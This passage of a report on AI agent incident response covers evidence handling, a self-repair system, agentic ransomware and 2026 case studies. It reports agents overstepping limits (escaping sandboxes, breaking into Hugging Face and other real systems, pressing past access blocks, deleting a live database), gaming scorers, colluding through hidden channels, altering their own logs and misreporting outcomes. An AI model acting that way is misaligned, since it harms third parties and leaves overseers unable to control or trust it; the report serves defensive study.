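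Responders should copy the agent's memory before changing it, then find every entry the agent wrote after it read the suspicious email. Restoring a version from before the agent read the email is simpler, but it works only if responders know when the poisoning began, and it discards useful notes made since. Deleting the whole memory would be safe for the agent's next task but would destroy evidence.

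### What evidence to preserve

Nelson and colleagues advise responders to preserve the integrity of incident data and record where it came from. They don't expect a formal chain of custody for every incident, but the company should consider early whether a prosecution is possible. An agent incident requires some records beyond those needed for an ordinary incident.

| Evidence | What it helps establish | How a company can lose it |
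|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context, including files and emails the agent read | What the user asked for and what may have misled the agent | The harness condenses earlier work into a summary |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Whether other agents have the same fault | The provider updates the model |
| Tools, with their descriptions and permissions | What the agent could do at the time | A vendor changes a connector |
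| Delegated authority: the person, tokens and approvals behind the task | Whether anyone authorised the action | Approval logs expire |
| Tool calls, processes and network connections | What ran | The harness never recorded a background process |
| Changed records, payments and sent messages | The harm, and who needs to know | Another firm holds the records |

The context is the easiest of these to lose because some harnesses keep it only while the agent runs. Responders may be able to save it by cutting off the agent's network access and pausing its machine before they end the process. If records are still leaking, though, responders have to stop the leak first.

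To protect privacy, OpenAI recommends preserving identifiers and the decisions made by controls while limiting sensitive content. These records are enough to establish what the agent did, but perhaps not why it did it. One compromise is to keep the full context for a few weeks and suspend its deletion as soon as an incident begins.

Responders can also ask the agent what happened, but they need to check its answer. An agent's account counts as evidence under NIST's definition, which includes anything that gives grounds for belief or disbelief. The agent that split a login token in two, for example, wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to get past the scanner. Loris Degioanni, chief technology officer of the security firm Sysdig, goes too far when he says in Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* that an agent's own account is "not evidence". But the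 account can be wrong or incomplete. Sysdig reports that the operating system's core records roughly seven processes for every action in an agent's own log. The firm sells a product that collects both records, so it benefits from this argument, but comparing the two is still sound advice.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce the behaviour

Engineers often investigate a fault in ordinary software by repeating the steps that led to it. With an agent, repeating the request may not reproduce the fault. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so one different word early on can lead to a different plan. The agent's inbox, the web pages it reads and the results from its tools may also have changed, and the provider may have replaced the model.

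Even with identical conditions, a rare behaviour needs many reruns. If an agent takes a harmful action with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs in 2% of runs, ten reruns have only an 18% chance of reproducing it, and it takes about 150 to reach a 95% chance. A few reruns without the behaviour therefore don't rule out the agent as the cause or show that a repair worked.

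Reruns are still useful for testing explanations. If the agent copies records in 30 of 100 runs with the suspicious email and in none of 100 without it, the email is very probably part of the cause. The engineer should run these tests on a copy of the environment with simulated tools, because reproducing the incident with real ones would repeat the harm.

### Effects that nobody can undo

The retailer can restore an altered customer record from a backup, but it can't take back information that a stranger has read. When it can't undo the damage, recovery means limiting further harm. The retailer can change any leaked passwords, ask the file-sharing service to remove the files, warn customers about fraud, and ask its bank to try to recall a payment.

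Repairs can introduce new errors if the agent did useful work at the same time. For example, restoring yesterday's copy of the database would remove today's legitimate orders along with the bad changes. A log that links each change to a task lets staff reverse only the agent's changes. Staff also have to look for decisions that people or other software based on the bad data, such as a refund that an employee approved because of a false note.

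OpenAI recommends that each deployment have written conditions for resuming work. For the retailer, the conditions might be that someone has removed the poisoned memory, a test has confirmed that the database rejects the old token, and a network rule blocks unknown file-sharing services. Of these, only the network rule would make a repeat less likely if a different email arrived with similar instructions.

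### AIR: an agent that repairs its own damage

The agent itself may be the fastest responder available, since it is already running and has the tools to reverse some of its actions. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this idea. People write rules in a simple language with three parts, shown here for a copied sensitive file.

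| Part of the rule | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Names the tool whose use activates the rule | The tool that runs Python code |
| Check | Describes the incident in ordinary language | The agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder |
| Remediate | Gives the steps for containment and recovery | Delete the copy, then confirm that no other sensitive files remain exposed |

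In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies a system file listing the machine's user accounts into a temporary folder. Because the agent used the Python tool, AIR has it examine the folder and compare the contents with the rule's description. The agent finds the copy, deletes it, checks for others and abandons the original task. It then writes a guardrail rule that blocks future plans to copy files from system folders into user folders.

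Even in this simple case, deleting the copy doesn't help if another program has already read it. Deleting it also removes evidence, so a company that used AIR would need to record the file's name, location and time before the agent deleted anything.

Xiao and colleagues tested three types of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, one that does household tasks in a simulated home, and one that uses a web browser. People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. The totals below come from adding up the paper's results for each risk category.

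| | Code agent | Household agent | Browser agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Tasks that led to an incident | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Incidents detected | 542 (95.6%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (93.6%) |
| Incidents repaired | 122 of 122 | 134 (93.7%) | 43 (91.5%) |
| Recurrence prevented | 535 (94.4%) | 138 (96.5%) | 43 (91.5%) |

Detection was above 90% for every agent. The paper's introduction claims rates above 95% for repair and preventing recurrence. The household agent's repair rate is lower, and the browser agent reaches that level only if one excludes the three incidents AIR never detected. All the rates exceed 90%, as the abstract states.

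The code agent's perfect repair record covers only 122 of its 567 incidents. Xiao and colleagues treated the other 445 as irreversible and did not score repairs for them. Some clearly were irreversible, such as posting sensitive files online. Others, such as writing a faulty search pattern, seem repairable if nobody has used the code yet. So for more than three-quarters of the incidents, the experiment tested whether AIR could detect the harm and prevent a repeat, but not whether it could undo the harm.

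#### Speed, false alarms and ablations

AIR took 7 to 12 seconds on average to detect an incident, and another 11 to 26 seconds to contain and repair it, depending on the agent. Writing the new guardrail rule took 36 to 94 seconds. On harmless tasks, the checks increased the household agent's running time by 44% and the browser agent's by 40%. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a quick pattern filter first, or having a smaller model do the check in parallel.

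AIR raised no false alarms on 50 harmless household tasks, several of which closely resembled dangerous ones. For example, the agent put a potato in a microwave in one harmless task and a fork in the dangerous version. With only 50 tasks, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. AIR also raised no false alarms on 35 browser tasks, but the agent failed to complete 27 of them for other reasons, so some may have given AIR little to misjudge. The code agent was not tested for false alarms in this way.

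Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, tested the repair instructions and the new guardrail rules. Without the repair instructions, the agent had to work out a remedy itself. The household agent's repair rate fell from 92.3% to 81.0% (the 92.3% differs slightly from the total in the table), and its response time rose from 22 to 29 seconds. The browser agent's repair rate fell from 97.7% to 76.6%. However, the 97.7% is 43 of the 44 detected incidents, while the 76.6% seems to be a share of all 47 incidents. Using all 47 for both, the drop is probably from 91.5% to 76.6%, which is still large. A company should therefore get better repairs if it writes down remedies in advance than if it just tells the agent to fix its mistake.

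To test the guardrail rules, the researchers ran the same sample of risky tasks three times and let AIR add or refine rules after each incident.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Between 6 and 11 rules per agent were enough. But AIR had already encountered the same tasks in earlier rounds, and the test included no harmless tasks, so a rule that blocked too much would have had an excellent score.

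Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write the original rules from example tasks. With those rules, the detection rate was 84.6% for the code agent, 96.0% for the household agent and 88.6% for the browser agent. Some of the generated rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but not other metal objects. Others called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file that had no backup. The researchers conclude that a person should check generated rules.

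The main difficulty with AIR is that the agent that caused the incident also diagnoses and repairs it. If it misidentified which files were sensitive, it may also misinterpret the check, and a hidden instruction that hijacked it could also make it report that nothing is wrong. The browser tests included phishing and misleading text, but no attacker who knew about AIR and tried to deceive its checks. The researchers also wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, but a company's next incident may not fit a known category. AIR is therefore most promising for frequent, well-understood mistakes with simple remedies. A separate system should hold the logs and the power to stop the agent.

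### When an attacker uses an agent

If an attacker's agent breaks into a company, the company can't shut the agent down, because it runs on someone else's machines. Responders can only isolate their own systems, revoke stolen credentials and ask outside providers to act. They may also have less time than they would against a human attacker.

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig believes is the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by a language-model agent. The agent entered through an internet-facing server with a known flaw and then attacked a separate production database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It displayed the encryption key once but never saved or sent it, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the data.

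Clark's best evidence of automation is a short sequence of timestamps. At 19:34:36, the agent tried to log in with an administrator account it had just created, and failed. 31 seconds later, it issued a script that identified a likely cause, deleted the account and created a new one. The next login succeeded 11 seconds after that. According to Clark, a person would have needed much longer to diagnose the error and write the fix.

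The operation as a whole was slower. One search for a way out of the database's restricted environment took about eight minutes, and Clark mentions similar behaviour in sessions weeks apart. Roey Eliyahu, head of the security firm Salt Security, argues in ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* that companies now have seconds rather than hours between the first signal and serious damage. The timestamps support this for individual steps, but the longer record suggests a company might have had several chances to notice the attack. Clark doesn't report when the victim noticed it or how long containment took, so the case doesn't show how fast a response has to be.

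The attack was also not entirely autonomous. Clark told ITPro that a person had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the initial credentials. According to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, neither the victim, law enforcement nor any other security firm had confirmed the account as of July 2026, and Sysdig sells products against such attacks. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) also cautions against alarm. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than a year, so ordinary maintenance would have blocked this point of entry.

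The same operator returned to the same entry server later in July. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that the agent took about five and a half minutes to rewrite its tools, over several attempts, until they worked. This time it used ransomware designed to destroy AI models. Clark puts the cost of rebuilding one company model at $75,000 to $500,000, and more if the training data was on the same machine. Some of Clark's wording, including references to planted text, suggests that the entry server was a decoy that Sysdig was watching. If so, the second report is better evidence of what the attacker's agent could do than of what a victim lost.

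The agent also wrote comments in its code explaining its choices, which Clark considers useful for detection. But responders shouldn't take such comments as fact. In one, the agent wrote that it had already copied the victim's data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

### When automated containment is justified

The number of further steps an attacker completes before containment is roughly

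$$k=\frac{T_d+T_c}{s}$$

where *T_d* is the time to detect the attack, *T_c* the time to contain it and *s* the time per step. Suppose a company detects an attack after one minute and a person needs another 20 minutes to isolate the machine. A human attacker who takes ten minutes per step would complete about two more steps. An agent that takes 30 seconds would complete 42. If software isolated the machine within ten seconds of the alarm, the agent would complete only two.

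Nelson and colleagues suggest that companies consider automating some containment, such as quarantining malware, moving an infected machine to an isolated network or halting a compromised container. They also want incident handlers to be able to select containment measures themselves. OpenAI would limit automated responses to narrow actions that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgment.

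Whether to automate a particular action depends on how often the alarm is right and how much a mistake would cost. If *H* is the harm that acting immediately would prevent, compared with waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm, automation is worthwhile when

$$\text{precision}>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose waiting for a person to respond would cost $20,000 on average in a real attack. Revoking one agent's token by mistake might cost $500 in lost work, so automatic revocation would save money even if only 3% of alarms were right. Shutting down the whole payment system by mistake might cost $200,000, so an automatic shutdown would save money only if at least 91% of alarms were right. Revoking the token should therefore be automatic, while shutting down the payment system should require a person's approval unless the alarm is exceptionally reliable.

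This calculation assumes that the alarms don't change once containment is automatic. An attacker who learns what triggers a shutdown may set it off to disrupt the company. Automated measures should therefore be easy to reverse and affect as few systems as possible.

Fast containment also prevents responders from watching the attacker. Nelson and colleagues note that some teams redirect an intruder to an isolated environment to gather evidence. They warn that delaying containment this way is dangerous and advise consulting lawyers first. The delay is more dangerous when the attacker is an agent that can correct an error in 31 seconds.

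### Who must be told, and when

Nelson and colleagues suggest involving the owners of the affected systems, legal staff and senior leaders, as well as human resources if an employee acted maliciously. The company may also have to inform customers, business partners, regulators or the police. The notification rules depend on its sector, its location and where its customers live. They change often, so the response plan needs a list of them that a lawyer keeps up to date.

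Most of these duties depend on the harm, regardless of whether a person or an agent caused it. If the retailer's agent sends customer records to a stranger, the company has a data breach, just as if an employee had sent them. These limits come from the main European and American rules as adopted, and later amendments and phased start dates may affect them.

| Rule, as adopted | Who reports | Time limit |
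|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (2016) | The organisation responsible for the personal data, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission's cyber disclosure rule (2023) | Listed companies, to investors | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material |
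| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the market surveillance authority | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident, with shorter limits for the gravest cases |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

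The two AI-specific rules in the table mainly concern firms that build AI systems, so a retailer that uses an agent for customer support would usually need to start with the general rules. In Europe it may also have to tell affected customers directly if a data breach puts them at high risk. In the United States each state has its own breach notification law, and banks, hospitals and some other organisations have further duties.

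An agent makes it harder to decide when the reporting period begins. At 10:20 the retailer knows that its agent tried to copy records, but it may not yet know whether any reached their destination. Under the European rule, the period begins when the company becomes aware of a breach, and the company can supply missing details later. The first report should separate what investigators have confirmed from the logs and what they only suspect. Contracts may set earlier deadlines for telling business customers. The retailer will also want to contact its model provider and connector vendors at once, because they may hold logs that it needs.

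### Drills and measured response times

Before a company gives agents broad autonomy, OpenAI recommends running response drills, including one with a compromised tool and another with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Its guide contains no results from such drills, so it doesn't show how much they shorten a response.

The available response times measure different things. AIR detected and repaired incidents in less than 40 seconds on average, but in test environments with prepared rules. OpenAI's times for its September incident cover the alarm and the start of human review, but not containment. Xiao and colleagues note that times reported in conventional security are often days or months because they cover whole breaches rather than single steps.

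A company can get more useful figures by running a drill with a harmless agent and a fake customer database. It should record when the alarm goes off, when the agent stops and when the database rejects the last request made with the old token. If the agent stops after four minutes but the requests continue for another 16 minutes, the team should work first on finding and revoking tokens, because stopping the agent sooner would not stop the export.

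## What incident reports and company surveys show

Drills measure prepared responses. Published incident reports can show how long companies take to respond when they are not expecting trouble, but few include enough detail to work this out. Most of the best-documented cases from 2026 come from AI laboratories testing their own models, and only a handful come from companies using agents in ordinary work.

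### Incidents in company deployments

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's question on a company forum. According to *Meta's AI agent went rogue, exposing internal data to unauthorised engineers* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, the agent posted an answer without being told to. The colleague followed the advice, and some engineers could then see systems they had no permission to see. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta gave it the second-highest rating on its severity scale. Meta says the data did not leave the company (Knowles, 2026, *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*).

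The agent's only unauthorised action was the forum post. A person made the change that exposed the data, presumably because the advice looked sound. If the agent had needed approval to post, the first employee might have found the advice convincing too and approved it. A control on the change itself, such as a second review before anyone widens access to user data, would apply whether an agent or a colleague suggested it.

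The second case is a flaw rather than an attack. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email instructing Copilot to pass on the user's sensitive files, without the user clicking on anything. Researchers at the firm Aim Security got past Microsoft's existing filters for hidden instructions and its limits on outgoing links, and reported the flaw to Microsoft in early 2025. Microsoft fixed it before Aim published its findings that June, and said it had not affected any customers. Because Microsoft runs the service, it could repair the flaw for everyone at once, but customers could do little until it did.

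A coding agent caused the third incident, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with an agent from the firm Replit. He had told it to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Replit then began separating the development database from the live one. Until then, the main protection had been an instruction, which the agent could violate.

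### How OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented agent incident so far. It began in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran in a sandbox without the classifiers, system prompts and Auto-review that protect OpenAI's products. They had no direct internet connection but could fetch software packages through a shared internal server. Agents found ways to use that server to exchange messages and reach the internet.

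OpenAI had several chances to notice before anyone outside was harmed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to the test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alarm. Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the package server, and shut it down |
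| 7 July | The tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and starts containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model that did most of the damage |

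The alarm that led to the investigation came eleven days after the agents regained internet access. It was set off by agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, its monitoring might have taken longer to find anything.

OpenAI linked its agent to the attack through the victim, Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a news agency report published by iTnews, cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

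The monitoring worked in June and early July insofar as it raised alarms and people investigated them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these alarms as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 5 July, staff took containment measures, revoking the agents' credentials and blocking the weak points they knew about, but they treated the episode mainly as a server fault. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was. The agents then found another flaw in the same server within about a day of the tests resuming.

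#### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and the research group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared server, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat the automatic scorer. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

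Accounts of the agents' motive differ slightly. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation, after the agent inferred that the site might host the solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. On either account, agents knew they were exceeding their task, so this was more than a factual mistake.

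METR also found that agents had altered records of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All of the changes were small. A monitor that relies only on an agent's transcript could therefore miss some of what the agent did.

The investigation has limits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, which could also redact non-public information. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and it says these agents are often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only a short period before and during the attack. METR did not check the account of the missed alarms because OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope. The account is more believable because it damages OpenAI, but OpenAI is the only source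 for much of it.

#### Detection and damage at Hugging Face

Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July, about two days after they entered its live systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts security alerts with helping staff connect several signals. But the company's later technical timeline, described in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, shows that several security tools produced signals during the attack and nobody raised their priority or combined them in time. The worst of the attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

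Safeguards on commercial AI models also slowed the investigation. When Hugging Face tried to use these models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, the safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Its staff switched to an open model on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, which they say would usually take days. A false alarm like this can prolong an attack, and a benchmark would probably not count that harm. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

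The number of actions exaggerates the damage because most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). The successful actions were still serious. Hugging Face confirmed access to five datasets of test solutions and some records of search queries, but found no changes to its public models or datasets. OpenAI reported a month later that agents had also downloaded four private code repositories, run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and modified a private repository, though nobody merged the change. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's own review had found no such unauthorised changes. Early statements about damage can therefore be incomplete even when the victim investigates carefully.

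#### Would the usual safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI argues that safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the activity. In preliminary experiments, Auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. When OpenAI replaced the simpler test setup with the instructions and harness from its coding product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

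The second result is surprising because written instructions are usually a weak safeguard. OpenAI changed the harness along with the instructions, so it is unclear which mattered more. OpenAI also ran both experiments itself, after the incident. Even a small failure rate may be too high when many agents share what they learn. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of getting one dangerous action past a check, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99.9%.

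### Two incidents that came to light much later

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open.

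At the first organisation, Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In another test, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems and led to the theft of a security company's credentials. The third organisation lost control of an internet-facing application. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, a day after it began looking, and told the organisations on 27 July. Two of them replied quickly, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

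The package registry responded faster than anyone else involved. Its automatic security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, without any information that an AI agent had published it. The removal limited the number of victims, but the package had already run on the 15 systems.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the model's alignment. This is reasonable for the open connection, but less so for the model's behaviour afterwards. In all four runs against the first organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion about a different target. Anthropic does not treat this as proof that newer models are safer, because the three tests were different.

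In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. According to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* entry, the agent was researching public spending on medicines and continued despite repeated access blocks. A person would probably have understood those blocks as a refusal. The agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government in September. Unlike the tasks in the security tests, this agent's task had no obvious connection to hacking.

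### The incidents compared

The detection times below run from the first harmful or forbidden access until someone recognised a problem. The Copilot flaw has only a repair time because there was no known attack.

| Incident | Safeguards in place | What failed or was missing | Who noticed | Time to detection | Time to containment | Completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2026 | Staff access permissions | Approval before the agent posted, and a check on the resulting change | Meta, through an internal alert | Within about 2 hours | About 2 hours | Staff could see restricted company and user data |
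| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Filters for hidden instructions, limits on outgoing links | Both | Outside researchers | No known attack | Months from report to repair | None known |
| Replit, July 2025 | Instruction to change nothing | Separation from the live database | The user | Not published | Not published | Live database deleted, later restored |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Sandbox, network limits, security alerts | Isolation of a shared server, and action on early alarms | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | About 2 days at Hugging Face, 11 days at OpenAI | 13 July at Hugging Face, from 20 July at OpenAI | Private data and code taken |
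| Anthropic's tests, found July 2026 | Prompt denying internet access, separate test machines | Network isolation and live monitoring | Anthropic, in a search of old records | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | Tests stopped on the day the search began | Three organisations compromised |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Access blocks on the portal | Limits on the agent after a refusal | OpenAI | About two months | Not published | Non-public files opened, files written to a server |

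The times are too imprecise to average, and they measure different things. Meta's two hours cover an exposure that stayed inside one company. In the Anthropic and Medicare cases, the agent had probably finished long before anyone noticed, so it was too late to stop it. The useful response at that point was to tell the affected organisation. Anthropic took three days to do this, and OpenAI did not do it until the month after it discovered the Medicare access.

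### How laboratory tests differ from company use

To test what their models could do in a cyberattack, OpenAI and Anthropic told them to break into something and switched off safeguards that would have interfered. A company running a customer-support agent doesn't do either of these things. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents, and a research prototype that it had trained to be persistent carried out most of the attack. These conditions make a break-in much more likely than in ordinary use, so the test incidents are not a sound basis for estimating how often a company's agents will attack someone.

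Both settings nevertheless share some weaknesses. A company may also believe it has isolated an agent when a shared service provides a way out. Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* quotes Ariel Assaraf, head of the monitoring firm Coralogix, on a similar incident in a test of Google's Gemini. He lists the missing controls as network isolation, a list of permitted targets, credentials with narrow permissions and an independent check before each action. Assaraf sells agent monitoring, but most of the controls he lists are ordinary enforced ones that a company can set up without his product.

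Ordinary deployments can also be more dangerous in one respect, because an agent can do serious damage without breaking into anything. An invoice agent already has access to payments and supplier records, whereas the test agents started with no customer data and had to find working credentials on the internet. The Replit and Meta incidents did not require advanced hacking skill.

### Which patterns survive the selection problem

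Published cases are a biased sample because blocked attempts rarely make the news. Suppose agents at each of two companies attempt 1,000 dangerous actions. The first company's guardrail stops 990 of them, the second's stops 500, and one in ten failures becomes public. Readers will learn of one incident at the first company and 50 at the second. The guardrail failed in every published case at both companies, so a high failure rate among published incidents is not evidence that guardrails fail often. Comparing the two incident counts is informative only if readers know that both companies faced the same number of dangerous actions.

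Anthropic has published some figures on actions that auto mode blocked, but providers rarely report attempts and failures for the same period. Anthropic's review of test runs is unusual because it gives the total number of runs. It found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate applies only to those tests, and the search may have missed some cases, but it separates how often incidents occurred from how severe they were.

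In these cases, agents seem to have broken limits that existed mainly in words or in people's assumptions. Replit's customer had forbidden changes, and Anthropic's agent had been told in its prompt that there was no internet. In IT Brew's *Agentic AI*, Arnav Garg of the security firm Rubrik argues that even the best guardrails would not have prevented several recent incidents because the failures lay in tools, configuration and network paths. He is talking about safeguards on conversation, since a correct network rule is also a guardrail and could have helped. The cases support his narrower point, but they can't show how much risk a missing control adds, because many companies probably have the same weaknesses and no incident. Measuring that risk would require comparing companies that have these weaknesses with companies that have better controls.

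Another pattern, seen at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, is that nobody fully acted on the warnings that came before the attack. Hindsight makes this pattern look stronger than it is, because investigators know which alarms came before the attack. The person on call on 27 June saw one alarm among others, in a test whose purpose was hacking, and did not know which alarms would later matter. If 99 of 100 such alarms are harmless, ignoring one is understandable, though a company may still decide to stop the test each time. OpenAI has not published how many similar alarms were harmless.

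There is better evidence that an intrusion can stay hidden for weeks. Selection works in the opposite direction here, because incidents that nobody detects can't appear in a table, so the true delays may be longer than the published ones. Anthropic found its cases only because it searched old records for a specific problem, and the first two victims to reply had noticed nothing. A company that relies on victims or staff to report problems is likely to miss the less noticeable ones.

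The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants developers to track such cases systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The 44 cases show that the behaviour is not unique to one laboratory, but a rising total could reflect better record-keeping. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

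Companies have reasons to stay silent about incidents, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and outside investigators can also feel pressure to hold back. METR acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in after the next incident. It says this concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Existing reports therefore depend on the goodwill of the companies they describe.

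Incident databases collect incidents that the press chose to cover. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an automatically written summary of news reports, attributes the exposure to an agent that gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval. It omits the employee who followed the advice. Someone who counted causes from such summaries would record the Meta case as a fully autonomous failure and might recommend the wrong control. Researchers can use these databases to find incidents, but they still have to read the underlying accounts.

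### What the surveys measure

Surveys could correct this bias by asking companies that have never been in the news. But the most widely repeated surveys come from firms that sell security or monitoring products, and they mostly record what managers believe.

Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the connections between programs, claims that 88% of organisations have had a confirmed or suspected security incident involving AI agents. Because the figure includes suspected incidents, a company where an agent leaked its customer list counts the same as one where somebody worried about an odd log entry and never resolved it. People often repeat the figure as the share of companies that have suffered an incident, which is a stronger claim than the survey question supports.

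The 88% is also a share of organisations, not of agents or sessions. If one session in 100,000 causes an incident, independently of the others, a company has an 88% chance of at least one incident after about 212,000 sessions. A large company might run that many in a year, so the 88% could be accurate even if agents very rarely cause incidents. It could also be accurate if a high proportion of sessions cause incidents but companies use agents very little.

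Articles also report that 97% of managers expect a serious agent incident within a year and that companies devote only 6% of their security budgets to the risk. The two figures usually appear together, but articles credit them to different firms, so it is difficult to know who answered and what exactly they were asked. The 97% is a forecast and reflects managers' worry more than the number of incidents that happened. The 6% is a poor measure of neglect because network rules, login systems and backups also protect a company from its agents and usually appear elsewhere in the budget. A company could spend nothing under the heading of agent security and still be better protected than one that bought a weak monitoring product.

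IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. About 90% of the IT leaders surveyed were confident they could find rogue agents, but only 26% believed they could gauge the effects within minutes. The article gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. Someone could reasonably give both answers, because finding an agent is easier than tracing every record it changed.

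The documented incidents give reason to doubt the 90%. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more expertise with agents than most companies, and they took between 11 days and several months to notice what their agents had done. The respondents may have been thinking of simpler cases, such as an agent stuck in a loop, but their answers reflect confidence that no drill confirmed. The 26% is probably more informative, since managers have little reason to understate their own abilities in a survey. However, a vendor that sells faster measurement has a strong incentive to publicise a low figure.

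IT Brew also cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that the amount of risky behaviour it detects from agents is growing 2.5 times as fast as the amount from people. This finding has the advantage of being based on detection records rather than opinions, but the growth rate needs to be compared with the growth in agent use. For example, if risky behaviour rose 10% in a year among people and 25% among agents, while the number of agents rose 60%, risky behaviour per agent would fall by about 22%, even though the total from agents would still be growing 2.5 times as fast as the total from people.

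### Comparing companies with and without a safeguard

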